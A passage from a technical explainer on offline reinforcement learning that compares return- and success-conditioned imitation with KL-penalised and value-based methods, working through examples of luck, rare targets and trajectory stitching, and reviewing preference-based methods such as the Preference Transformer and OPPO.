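The cap also limits how often people will prefer the new policy's output to the old one's. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n draws beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is two-thirds for pairs. In the route example, the win rate for pairs is 64% if a tie counts as half a win, while a policy that always took C would win 90% of the time. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) extends the analysis to judges who are sometimes inconsistent. It shows that with at least three possible responses, supervised training on preferred samples cannot reach a 100% win rate against the starting model, however much data there is.

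There are several ways round the cap:

- **Larger groups.** Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study image generators that offer a user several pictures and later train on the one the user picks. With K pictures, one round multiplies any picture's probability by less than K.
- **A stricter label.** The general cap is 1/P(good). A label that only the top 10% of outputs receive allows a tenfold increase.
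- **Guidance.** With w = 3, the policy trained on winners takes route C 62% of the time, about three times as often as the original drivers did.
- **Repetition.** The new policy can produce the next set of pairs, and each round can double the probability again.

Ferbach and colleagues also connect repetition to the KL penalty. They assume that users pick each picture with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. As K grows, one round of training on the chosen pictures multiplies each picture's probability by exp(r) and rescales, which is the KL-penalised update with β = 1. Repeating this for t rounds gives the optimum for β = 1/t. If training continues with no other data, the model eventually produces only the pictures with the highest reward, so repeated imitation can reduce variety just as optimising with a very small penalty does.

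Neither approach can represent cyclic preferences, because a reward and P(good | a) each give only one number per answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of the pooled judgements favour answer 1 over answer 2, two-thirds favour 2 over 3, and two-thirds favour 3 over 1. No set of rewards can reproduce this, because the three reward differences around the cycle must add up to zero, while the observed log-odds add up to 3 log 2. The best Bradley-Terry fit makes all three rewards equal. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often, each wins half its comparisons, so conditioning on winners doesn't change the policy.

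### What conditioning on success optimises

The comparison so far has used the logarithm of a success probability as the reward, which few people would choose. Russo considers the ordinary goal of succeeding more often, and finds that conditioning exactly solves a different optimisation problem.

The problem belongs to a family known as trust-region methods. These methods estimate how much a change of policy would help, using data from the old policy, and look for the most helpful change within a set distance of the old policy. Like the KL penalty, the limit keeps the policy close to its data. Usually an engineer chooses the limit and measures distance by KL divergence. In Russo's theorem, the distance is the chi-squared divergence:

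χ² = sum over actions of (new(a) − reference(a))² / reference(a)

The data determine the limit through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence. For a given state, this is the variance in the probability of eventual success across actions drawn from the behaviour policy, divided by the square of the mean probability. It is zero if all the available actions are equally likely to lead to success, or if the behaviour policy always takes the same action.

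The proof starts from Bayes' rule. In the notation used earlier, P(good | a) is the action value Q and P(good) is the state value V. Since the advantage A is Q − V, the conditioned policy is:

new(a) = reference(a) × (1 + A(s,a) / V(s))

The percentage change in each action's probability is therefore its advantage divided by the value. Route C succeeds 80% of the time against an average of 41%. Its advantage is 39 percentage points, which is 95% of the average, so its probability rises by 95%, from 0.20 to 0.39. The chi-squared limit restricts the average squared size of these percentage changes. Under this limit, the changes that most increase the average success rate are proportional to the advantages, and Bayes' rule produces changes of this form.

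The formula also yields an identity that holds in every state:

relative advantage of the new policy = χ² change in the policy = action-influence

For the three routes, all three quantities equal 0.327:

- The success rate rises from 0.410 to 0.544, a relative gain of 0.327.
- The chi-squared change is 0.131 for route A, 0.014 for B and 0.181 for C, which add up to 0.327 before rounding.
- The success probabilities have a variance of 0.0549, and dividing by 0.41² gives 0.327.

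The identity implies that exact conditioning on success never makes the policy worse, because action-influence can't be negative. But the gain may be tiny. In Russo's example, a behaviour policy chooses equally often between two slot machines, one paying out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. After conditioning on a payout, the policy picks the better machine with probability 0.505. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement. With enough data, an optimiser with a weak enough penalty would identify the better machine and always choose it.

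Because action-influence depends on relative differences, conditioning works best when success is rare. If one machine pays out twice in 1,000 tries and the other once, a single round of conditioning raises the success rate by 11%, although the machines differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. If they pay out 99% and 90% of the time, the gain is only 0.2%, because when nearly every attempt succeeds, a success reveals little about which action was better. A policy that improves by imitating its own successes should therefore improve more slowly as its success rate rises, even while clear differences between actions remain.

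The identity also makes it possible to test for improvement without running new trials. The test uses the chi-squared change, which requires only the action probabilities of the old and new policies at states that successful trajectories visited. A small change means a small improvement. This is reliable for exact conditioning, but Russo leaves open how well it works for large networks trained on limited data, where learning errors can also change the policy.

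A chi-squared trust region restricts rare actions much more than a KL trust region of the same size. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in 10,000 times, and both trust regions have a limit of 0.327. The KL limit allows the new policy to take the action about 6% of the time, while the chi-squared limit allows about 0.6%. Dropping bad actions uses little of either limit. So if the best action is one that the drivers almost never tried, a single round of plain conditioning will leave it rare, and an optimiser with a trusted reward model can do much better.

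### Raising the bar for success

Many tasks produce a score instead of a success or failure, so we have to decide what counts as "good". The guarantee still holds if we scale the return to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory good with a probability equal to its return. For example, a trajectory with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a good label. The overall probability of a good label is then the expected return, so conditioning on the label can't lower the expected return.

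People more often set a threshold and call everything above it good. Cloning the top 10% of trajectories works this way, and asking a decision transformer for a high return is similar. Russo gives an exact formula for what the threshold does in each state:

gain with threshold / gain with faithful label = √(action-influence with threshold / action-influence with faithful label) × correlation

The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the true return and their advantages under the threshold label. A threshold can help by separating the actions more sharply, but it hurts if it separates them by a quality that doesn't track the true return.

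Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines, which the behaviour policy plays equally often. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, but individual payments tend to be close to 0 or 1. The special machine pays 0.9 on average, and its payments are rarely far from that. Russo gives the ordinary machines slightly different volatilities, but the table uses the middle of the range, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, for all of them to make the arithmetic easy to check.

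| What counts as good | Chance for an ordinary machine | Chance for the special machine | New probability of the special machine | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 50% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 6.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A bar of 0.8 gives more than twice the gain of the faithful label, because the special machine clears it nearly every time and the ordinary ones usually don't. With a bar of 0.99, the policy moves away from the best machine and ends up worse than where it started, because the ordinary machines are more volatile and reach extreme values more often. The loss is small here only because every ordinary machine has an average reward of at least 0.5. If the most volatile machines were also the worst, the same bar would cause a large loss.

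With the stricter label recommended earlier, the policy can move further, but a larger move helps only if the label still tracks what the user values. An explicit model of the expected payment would rank the special machine first regardless of how widely the payments vary.

### From one decision to a whole trajectory

A language model's answer is a sequence of decisions, one per token, and a drive is a sequence of decisions too. The Bayes formula also applies to whole trajectories, so among successful trajectories, each one appears in proportion to its reference probability times its chance of success. A policy that conditions step by step reproduces that distribution if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the state and action fully determine the next state. Text generation is deterministic in this sense because choosing a token just adds it to the text. Traffic is random, and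 although a policy can copy what drivers did on the days when the lights were green, it can't make the lights green. In a random environment, the policy's trajectories no longer match the reweighted distribution, but Russo's guarantee of improvement still holds if the label is the true measure of success.

Even in a deterministic environment, guidance at each step gives a different policy from a KL-penalised optimum over whole trajectories when the guidance weight w is above 1. Suppose a driver chooses between a motorway and a country road, then between two exits, with equal probability each time. On the motorway, customers always approve of the first exit and never of the second. On the country road, they approve half the time, whichever exit the driver takes.

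Under the old policy, both roads lead to approval half the time, so conditioning does not favour either. It does favour the first motorway exit, which raises the approval rate from 50% to 75%. A guidance weight of 3 does not raise it further, because the two roads still look equal and the choice of motorway exit is already certain. Optimising over whole trajectories, with β = 1/3 and the log approval probability as the reward, gives the motorway and its first exit 80% of the probability and raises the approval rate to 90%. Step-by-step conditioning misses this gain because it evaluates each road using the old policy's behaviour, whereas trajectory optimisation accounts for the better choice of exit that will follow.

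A second round of conditioning would use data from the improved policy, in which the motorway always leads to approval. The resulting policy would take the motorway two-thirds of the time, raising the approval rate to 83%. Plain conditioning on a fixed log therefore gives only one round of improvement, while a method that learns values for an improving policy can carry out many rounds on the same log if its value estimates are accurate enough.

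Repetition eventually reaches the best policy under idealised conditions. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an algorithm that repeatedly imitates its own actions in proportion to the return that followed. The proof assumes the policy can represent any set of probabilities exactly, with no neural network approximation. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this update is equivalent to success conditioning, and adds explicit bounds on how many rounds are enough. The number can be large. With a single decision, t exact rounds have the same effect as a guidance weight of t, so the policy for Russo's two slot machines would need about 110 rounds to pick the better one 90% of the time. An action with zero probability in the reference policy stays at zero in every round,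 as it does in the KL-penalised optimum.

So far we have assumed that the policy has learned the conditional probabilities perfectly. When it hasn't, Russo bounds the difference in success rate from exact conditioning by √(M × Δ / 2), where Δ is the extra prediction loss per successful trajectory and M measures how far the states on successful recorded trajectories differ from those the new policy visits. In a deterministic environment M is 1, so an extra loss of 0.02 could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, most of the 13 that conditioning gained in the route example. The loss adds up over the trajectory, so a 1,000-token answer reaches 0.02 with an average extra loss of only 0.00002 per token. The bound is a worst case, and typical errors may do far less harm, but we can conclude little about a long task from a guarantee for exact conditioning until we have measured how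 well the network fits.

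## When does conditioning choose the wrong action?

Conditioning can choose the wrong action when high returns in the data came from luck, when the target return is rare, or when the best behaviour combines parts of different trajectories. More data does not solve the problems of luck and combining trajectories. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three, but most bring back a learned model of values or of the environment. Value-based methods avoid these failures in principle, but they need their own assumptions and sometimes do worse in practice.

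### Imitating lucky gamblers

*You Can't Count on Luck* describes a game with one decision and three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The mild gamble gives 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the severe gamble loses 5 on average. The players in the log chose each action equally often.

Suppose a user asks for a return of 1. All the safe plays match this target, and so do half the plays of the mild gamble. A policy that fits the log perfectly therefore gambles a third of the time:

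(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The policy's average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although the safe action would have guaranteed the return of 1 that the user asked for. More data doesn't help, because the share of gambles among the matching plays stays the same.

The mistake comes from leaving out the gambles that lost. Among plays that ended with a return of 1, the mild gamble won every time. The paper considers a policy that remembers the whole episode and has learned from unlimited data. It proves that such a policy reliably reaches a target if and only if selecting the trajectories that met the target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. This is always true in deterministic environments, but not in this game, where the selection raises the mild gamble's chance of winning from 1/2 to 1.

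Conditioning can even do worse than behaviour cloning. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action has a 1% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing, while the other always pays 10. A policy conditioned on 100 always takes the first action and earns 1 on average. Behaviour cloning earns 5.5 on average if the log contains both actions equally often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the error as choosing actions with a high upper tail instead of a high average. The same error occurred when the bar for Russo's slot machines was too high. Conditioning on 10 would solve the problem here, but the user would have to know that 10 is the best reliable result.

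Luck can also come from other players. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent was weak. An earlier method corrects for this by replacing each recorded return with the worst-case return against any opponent, but this is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

The standard benchmarks don't test for this problem, because their simulated running robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. The decision transformer's good scores on them are therefore little evidence of how well it would do on tasks such as driving in traffic.

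### How much randomness is too much?

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target:

target return − expected return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

- H is the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.
- ε measures randomness. Each state and action has a usual reward and a usual next state, and ε is the highest probability, over all states and actions, that something else happens.
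- α measures how common the target is. It is the lowest probability, over all starting states, that the behaviour policy achieves exactly the target return.

The theorem assumes perfect learning and a target that decreases by the amount of each reward received, as in a decision transformer. The starting state may be random.

If an episode has 10 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of something unusual, and one trajectory in ten reaches the target, the policy falls short of the target by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The bound depends on 1/α because flukes can make up a large share of the successes when successes are rare. With no randomness, ε is 0 and the policy achieves its target exactly, provided the target occurs in the data.

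Lowering the target doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise both return 0. The behaviour policy takes the good action only 10% of the time, so good actions that returned 1 make up 9% of the log (0.1 × 0.9), and so do bad actions that returned 1 (0.9 × 0.1). A policy conditioned on 1 therefore picks each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5, when always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the log is 0, and a policy conditioned on 0 takes the bad action about 99% of the time.

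This failure is milder than the one with the prize of 100. The behaviour policy earned 0.18, so conditioning on 1 still improved the result greatly, as Russo's guarantee requires. A guidance weight of 3 would raise the share of good actions from 50% to 99%. Guidance would not help with the prize of 100, because conditioning on that prize already makes the policy gamble every time.

### When the target is too rare

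Even in a deterministic environment, the data must contain enough trajectories that reach the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this return coverage and show that it can require an impossible amount of data.

In their example, an agent first chooses between two branches. On the better branch, a good action earns a reward of 1 at every step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse branch, a good action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Any other action ends the rewards.

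Reaching a total of k takes k good actions on the better branch and 2k on the worse one. The probability of that total is proportional to 0.1^k on the better branch and to 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k, on the worse one. Each extra point in the target makes the worse branch 2.5 times as likely relative to the better one, so asking for a higher total makes the policy more likely to choose the worse branch. This changes only when the target exceeds H/2, because the worse branch cannot produce a total that high. The behaviour policy exceeds H/2 at most once in 10^(H/2) trajectories, which is once in ten billion for a 20-step episode.

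Dynamic programming, the basis of most value-based methods, avoids this problem. It works backwards from the end of the episode and calculates the value of an action as its reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. It therefore needs examples of each step, but not of a whole successful run. If the behaviour policy picks the two branches equally often, about one trajectory in 20 shows a good action on the better branch, so a few hundred trajectories would contain plenty of examples.

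Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested neural networks on the problem. A point moved on a plane in a random walk that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. In one version, the reward was 1 at the goal, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so few if any trajectories had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved one. In another version, the reward fell gradually with distance from the goal. Return-conditioned policies did well there, although implicit Q-learning (IQL), a value-based method, did better. A network can evidently learn something about rare returns from common ones if the reward changes smoothly enough.

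### Why conditioning can't combine two half-good drives

Suppose that a log contains two kinds of drive, equally common, which start at the same place and cross at a depot:

| Drive | Reward before the depot | Reward after the depot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The best drive would take the first driver's road to the depot and the second driver's road from there, for a total of 8. Combining parts of trajectories in this way is called stitching.

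Both drives match a target of 5, so the conditioned policy picks either first road with equal probability. If it picks the good road, it receives 4 and has a return-to-go of 1. At the depot, that matches the bad road, so the policy takes it and finishes with 5. If it starts on the bad road, it has a return-to-go of 4, takes the good road next and also finishes with 5. The policy achieves the return the user asked for, but no target in the log leads to 8.

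Asking for 8 might work by chance. The data don't determine the first choice, but if the policy takes the good road, its remaining target is 4, and the depot data then point to the good road again. Dynamic programming chooses correctly without relying on chance. It gives the depot a value of 4, the best reward available from there, and so values the two first roads at 4 + 4 = 8 and 1 + 4 = 5.

A long memory makes it harder to stitch together good parts of different trajectories. A decision transformer takes into account the road a driver took to the depot as well as the driver's current position, and no driver in the log took the good road both in and out. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw this effect in a simulated maze, where some trajectories went up from the start without reaching the goal and others reached the goal from the left side. A small network that received only the current state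 and a return did almost as well as value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. The small network also failed once the data included trajectories that went right from the start. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where conditioning on the return led it to the goal.

*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this limitation applies to every return-conditioned method without memory. For each such method, there is a deterministic environment in which its return is at least half a point below the best possible, even if the data include every action in every state. The method learns only from states, actions and returns-to-go, and two environments with different rewards can produce identical records of these even though no single policy is right for both.

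### Conditioning only on what the agent controls

The method in *You Can't Count on Luck*, called ESPER, replaces each recorded return with an average that chance doesn't affect. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts trajectories into clusters. Training rewards it if the cluster helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it if the cluster helps to predict what the environment does next.
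2. A second network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to imitate the data with this average as its input.

In the gambling game, the clusters correspond to the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and −5. A user who asks for 1 now gets the safe action every time.

The researchers compared ESPER with a decision transformer and conservative Q-learning on the gambling game and two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one that always played in that column and relied on that mistake. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile. The highest possible average is 1 in each game, and the table shows each method's best result.

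| Game | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER also kept the preference input useful, since changing the target could set its win rate at 2048 anywhere from 30% to 80%. The method requires a model of the environment, which may be hard to learn. It also requires adversarial training, which trains two networks against each other and can be very sensitive to the settings.

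Yang and colleagues also point out that two clusters may have the same average return but contain very different behaviour, and a policy that receives only the average will mix them. Their method, dichotomy of control, gives the policy a learned code for the future instead of a number. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions, but a constraint removes anything it reveals about rewards and next states beyond what the history and current action already show. In the example with the prize of 100, the code can reveal that a player gambled but not that the player won.

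At run time, the algorithm draws many codes, estimates the average return for each with a learned value function, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's actual average return equals this estimate if the constraint holds and learning is exact. In their test on the problem where no target return helps, the method came close to the best possible result from 1,000 samples, while return conditioning favored neither action.

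Neither method solves stitching. In a deterministic environment, ESPER puts each trajectory in its own cluster and becomes ordinary return conditioning. Yang and colleagues say their method also falls short on stitching.

### Bringing back values or a model of the environment

*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues) addresses both problems by conditioning on advantage, as Kumar and colleagues did in 2019. It first fits value functions by dynamic programming, then labels each recorded action with its estimated advantage and trains a transformer on the labelled data. Another network predicts the highest advantage available in each state, and the transformer takes this prediction as input at run time.

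For the two drives, the average value at the depot is 2.5 under the behaviour policy, so the good road out, worth 4, has an advantage of +1.5. The good road in is worth 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 and the average at the start is 5, so its advantage is also +1.5. A policy that sees only the current state and aims for +1.5 at each decision therefore scores 8. Advantages also average over chance, so a lucky outcome doesn't inflate an action's label. They also work for logs broken into fragments, where nobody can calculate the return-to-go.

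ACT has a setting that shifts its value estimates from the average outcome towards the best outcomes in the data. This allows more stitching, but the formula for state values doesn't distinguish good outcomes caused by good actions from those caused by luck. With the setting at 0.9, a state whose only action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability gets a value of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Gao and colleagues report that ACT clearly outperformed earlier sequence models and roughly matched the leading value-based methods.

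*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps the target return as the input but changes the training loss. A learned value model, called the critic, predicts the mean and spread of the return for each action. One loss term penalises failing to match the recorded action, and a second penalises choosing an action whose predicted return differs from the target. If the target is 100, the second term is lower for the sure 10 than for the gamble, because the gamble's average is only 1. The weight of the second term determines how far it overrides imitation.

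This critic learns from the total returns of recorded trajectories and does not work backwards step by step, so on the two-drive log it would rate both first roads at 5 and could not identify the better one. The paper still reports improvements on benchmark tasks that need stitching, so the critic may generalise usefully between similar states in larger datasets.

Zhou and colleagues leave conditioning unchanged and create better data for it. Their method, MBRCSL, learns a model of the environment and a copy of the behaviour policy, then uses both to simulate new trajectories. It keeps only those whose predicted return exceeds the best return in the original data, and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. For the two drives, a quarter of the simulated trajectories would take both good roads and score 8.

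In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, MBRCSL averaged 91.5, the decision transformer 57.2 and conservative Q-learning 34.8. On three simulated robot tasks that required two skills in sequence, MBRCSL succeeded between 48% and 68% of the time, and the decision transformer never succeeded. But simulation may be slow to find good combinations when a task needs many of them. If there were 20 crossings instead of one, and a coin toss decided the road at each, fewer than one simulated trajectory in a million would take the good road every time. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem. In such environments, selecting the trajectories with the highest simulated returns could easily favor lucky ones.

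Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, change only the target. At every step, their method, R²CSL, sets it to the highest return that any recorded trajectory achieved from the current state. In the two-drive example, the target at the depot is 4 regardless of what came before, so the policy always leaves by the good road. But at the start both roads have a recorded return of 5, so the policy still chooses between them with equal probability and averages 6.5.

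An extension solves this by relabelling the data. It replaces the first drive's return of 5 with 4 + 4 = 8, the reward on the first road plus the best return from the depot. We can then condition the policy on a return of 8. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, H − 1 passes of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that the data support. Each pass closely resembles a step of dynamic programming, so the guarantee comes from restoring much of the dynamic programming that conditioning left out.

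R²CSL's practical gains without a value function were uneven. Across nine locomotion datasets, a small network averaged 58.2 with the best of three fixed targets and 66.9 with R²CSL. A decision transformer's average rose only from 74.7 to 76.4. On a medium-sized maze that requires stitching, a decision transformer scored 0 and its R²CSL version scored at most 3.4, while a version with a learned Q function scored about 50.

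In random environments, R²CSL can make the luck problem worse, because the highest recorded return may be due to luck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is still unsolved.

The table compares the average returns of these methods on the two small examples. It assumes exact learning, policies that depend only on the current state, and the highest target that each method's data allow. The critic-guided method is omitted because its result depends on the critic's weight.

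| Method | Sure 10 or 1% chance of 100 | Two drives | What it learns besides the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | 1 | 5 | Nothing |
| ESPER | 10 | 5 | Clusters, their average returns and a model of the environment |
| Dichotomy of control | 10 | 5 | Codes, their values and a check for information about chance |
| ACT | 10 | 8 | Value functions and the highest advantage in each state |
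| MBRCSL | No simulated return above 100 | 8 | A model of the environment and a copy of the behaviour policy |
| R²CSL | 1 | 6.5, or 8 with relabelling | The best recorded return from each state |
| Dynamic programming | 10 | 8 | A value function |

Some fixes also limit the user's choice of performance level, which is part of conditioning's appeal. ACT and R²CSL set their own input to the highest value the data supports, and MBRCSL trains only on trajectories with higher returns than any in the original dataset. ESPER and the critic-guided transformer are better suited to users who want that choice.

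### What value-based methods need instead

Value-based methods require data that cover the states and actions of a good policy, as well as Bellman completeness, a condition on the functions that the value network can represent. They don't require a nearly deterministic environment or a good choice of target.

Dynamic programming repeatedly replaces a value estimate with the reward plus the best estimated value in the next state. Bellman completeness means that the network can represent the result of this update for every value function it can represent. Being able to represent the correct final values is not enough, because the network may be unable to represent an estimate that the learner needs before reaching them. A bigger network doesn't necessarily solve this, because it can represent more functions and must also represent their updates.

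Zhou and colleagues construct environments in which the final values follow a simple pattern but the rewards change irregularly from state to state. A learner that starts with all values at zero must represent these irregular rewards after its first update. With two-layer networks, the value network must grow in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number of units. The comparison assumes that the data contain expert trajectories, so it doesn't show that conditioning could have discovered the good behaviour.

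Value learning can also be unstable because it trains estimates on other estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists avoiding this instability as an advantage of conditioning, but adds that conditioning may struggle when the stitched path never appeared in the data.

In experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, value-based methods outperformed return-conditioned policies on most of the benchmark datasets, with the largest gap on mazes that required stitching. But the decision transformer did best on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. IQL did about as well as the smaller return-conditioned network, and TD3+BC, a simpler value-based method, was highly unstable. The demonstrations were good but not optimal, and rewards were frequent enough to distinguish the better ones. The value-based methods recovered when trained on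 5,000 expert demonstrations of the same task.

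## Given only human comparisons, is a reward model needed?

A policy can learn from human comparisons without a reward model. On simulated running robots, methods without a reward model scored about as well as methods with one, although differences between implementations make any ranking of the methods unreliable. Methods without a reward model still learn something that ranks behaviour, such as a distance to an ideal trajectory or a classifier that predicts people's choices. If a method does learn rewards, conditioning the policy can limit the damage from errors in them.

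### The shared test

To test a method, most researchers in this area take an offline dataset such as D4RL, remove the rewards, and ask people to compare pairs of segments (short stretches of the recorded trajectories). The method learns a policy from the large unlabelled dataset and the few comparisons. The researchers then score the policy with the removed rewards, on a scale where 0 is again random behaviour and 100 is expert.

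Kim and colleagues collected comparisons that several later papers reuse. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of segments per dataset themselves. Each segment lasted 100 steps, or about three seconds, and labelling most datasets took at most ten minutes of a person's time. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 2,000 comparisons per dataset from crowd workers.

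With so few labels, imitating only the preferred segments fails. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried this on four locomotion datasets and got an average score of 9.2, compared with 99.7 from training on the true rewards. A few hundred three-second clips probably show too little of the task, so the more successful methods use the comparisons to label or sort the rest of the logged data.

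### A reward for every step

A reward model has to turn a judgement about a whole segment into a number for each step, and many sets of numbers fit the same judgements. The Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues scores a segment by a weighted sum:

score of a segment = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each reward r depends on the segment so far, while the weight w depends on the whole segment, including what happens later. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two segments' scores. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

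Kim and colleagues compute the reward r for every step in the log, using the most recent 100 steps. They discard the weights and use the rewards in the second stage, where they run IQL, the value-based method from the previous section. The table gives their results with human labels, averaged over four datasets of each kind.

| Reward given to IQL | Maze | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
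| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Current state and action only, equal weights | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Depends on history, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The Preference Transformer's gain in the mazes is convincing because it did best in all four. Most of its locomotion gain over the simplest reward model comes from one dataset, where the simple model scored 11.6 and the Preference Transformer 84.5. When Gao and colleagues reran both methods on the same human labels, the simple model scored 64.3 on that dataset. The gap across all four locomotion datasets narrowed, with the simple model averaging 77.7 and the Preference Transformer 80.6.

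The source of the labels matters too. When a program generated the comparisons from the true rewards, the simple reward scored 79.6 on locomotion and the Preference Transformer 80.1. In one maze comparison, the program preferred the robot closer to the goal, even though that robot was lying on its back. The human labeller chose the other. Human comparisons contain judgements that the benchmark's reward leaves out, so tests with programmed labels may make the simple model look better than it is.

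Tu and colleagues found that the simple reward worked better than the Preference Transformer's. They trained on 200-step segments but needed rewards for episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In one 712-step episode of a hopping robot, the Preference Transformer's reward hardly responded to jumps and landings, and for most of the episode it rose and fell every 200 steps. They suspect the model can't handle sequences longer than those it trained on, and that cutting an episode into 200-step pieces creates the cycle. Kim and colleagues' moving window of recent steps might avoid this.

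### Searching for a code instead of a reward

OPPO is the method of Kang and colleagues that conditions a policy on a learned code instead of assigning rewards to steps. Alongside the trajectory encoder and the policy, it learns one extra code, z*, that stands for the ideal trajectory. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Take trajectories from the log, encode each one, and train the encoder and policy so that the policy reproduces the recorded actions when given the code.
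2. Take labelled pairs, and adjust the encoder and z* so that z* lies closer to the code of the preferred trajectory than to the code of the rejected one.

The loss for the second update is:

max(0, distance(z*, preferred) − distance(z*, rejected) + margin)

Suppose codes are points on a line, with the preferred trajectory at 3, the rejected one at 1, and a margin of 1. If z* is at 1.5, it is 1.5 from the preferred trajectory and 0.5 from the rejected one, so the loss is 2. Moving z* to 2.5 reduces the loss to zero. At run time, the policy receives z* as its preference input.

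The loss would also be zero with z* at 10, far from both trajectories. So z* could end up as an input the policy never saw in training, like a target return that nothing in the log matches. This doesn't seem to have happened in practice, since Kang and colleagues found that z* stayed close to the code of an expert trajectory.

Although OPPO has no reward model, the distance to z* ranks whole trajectories, as a comparison model does. But OPPO uses this ranking only to choose the policy's input, and does not need to identify which step made a trajectory good.

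Kang and colleagues first tested OPPO with programmed labels on nine locomotion datasets. It averaged 79.7, compared with 79.4 for a decision transformer with the true rewards and 75.9 for one with learned rewards. They argue that a single number per step is an information bottleneck, because it can't carry everything that a comparison reveals about the task. The results give this argument little support. All of OPPO's advantage over learned rewards comes from the three Hopper datasets, where the runs with learned rewards varied widely. On the other six datasets, learned rewards averaged 73.6 and OPPO averaged 72.4.

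These results also used 50,000 comparisons, far more than people are likely to provide. With 500, OPPO's average on the Hopper datasets fell from 94.4 to 83.6.

With human labels, OPPO did better relative to reward models. On the four locomotion datasets that Kim and colleagues had labelled, it averaged 95.6, against 83.7 for the Preference Transformer with IQL. On the robot-arm tasks it averaged 88.8 against 74.7. It also beat IQL with the true rewards, which scored 84.4 on locomotion and 78.6 on the robot-arm tasks. The true rewards determine the score, so much of OPPO's advantage probably comes from imitation being more reliable than value learning on this data. On one Hopper dataset, IQL with true rewards averaged 73.6 with a standard deviation of 41.5 between runs, while OPPO averaged 107.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The decision transformer with learned rewards is a fairer comparison,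 because it also imitates.

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced z* with the code of the highest-return trajectory in each dataset. The average score fell from 79.7 to 64.7, and they conclude that z* represents a better trajectory than any in the data. But a code fitted to thousands of comparisons may instead be a more dependable input to the policy than the code of any single trajectory. Half of one HalfCheetah dataset comes from an expert, yet the code of its best trajectory produced a score of only 48.3, so the policy evidently failed to reproduce that trajectory.

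In principle, a second user could compare some trajectories, fit a second z* and run the same policy with it. But OPPO works best when the comparisons also help train the encoder. When Kang and colleagues let the comparisons adjust only z*, the average score on three datasets fell from 66.8 to 61.4. The set of codes is therefore partly tailored to whoever labelled the training data.

### Scoring the policy against the comparisons

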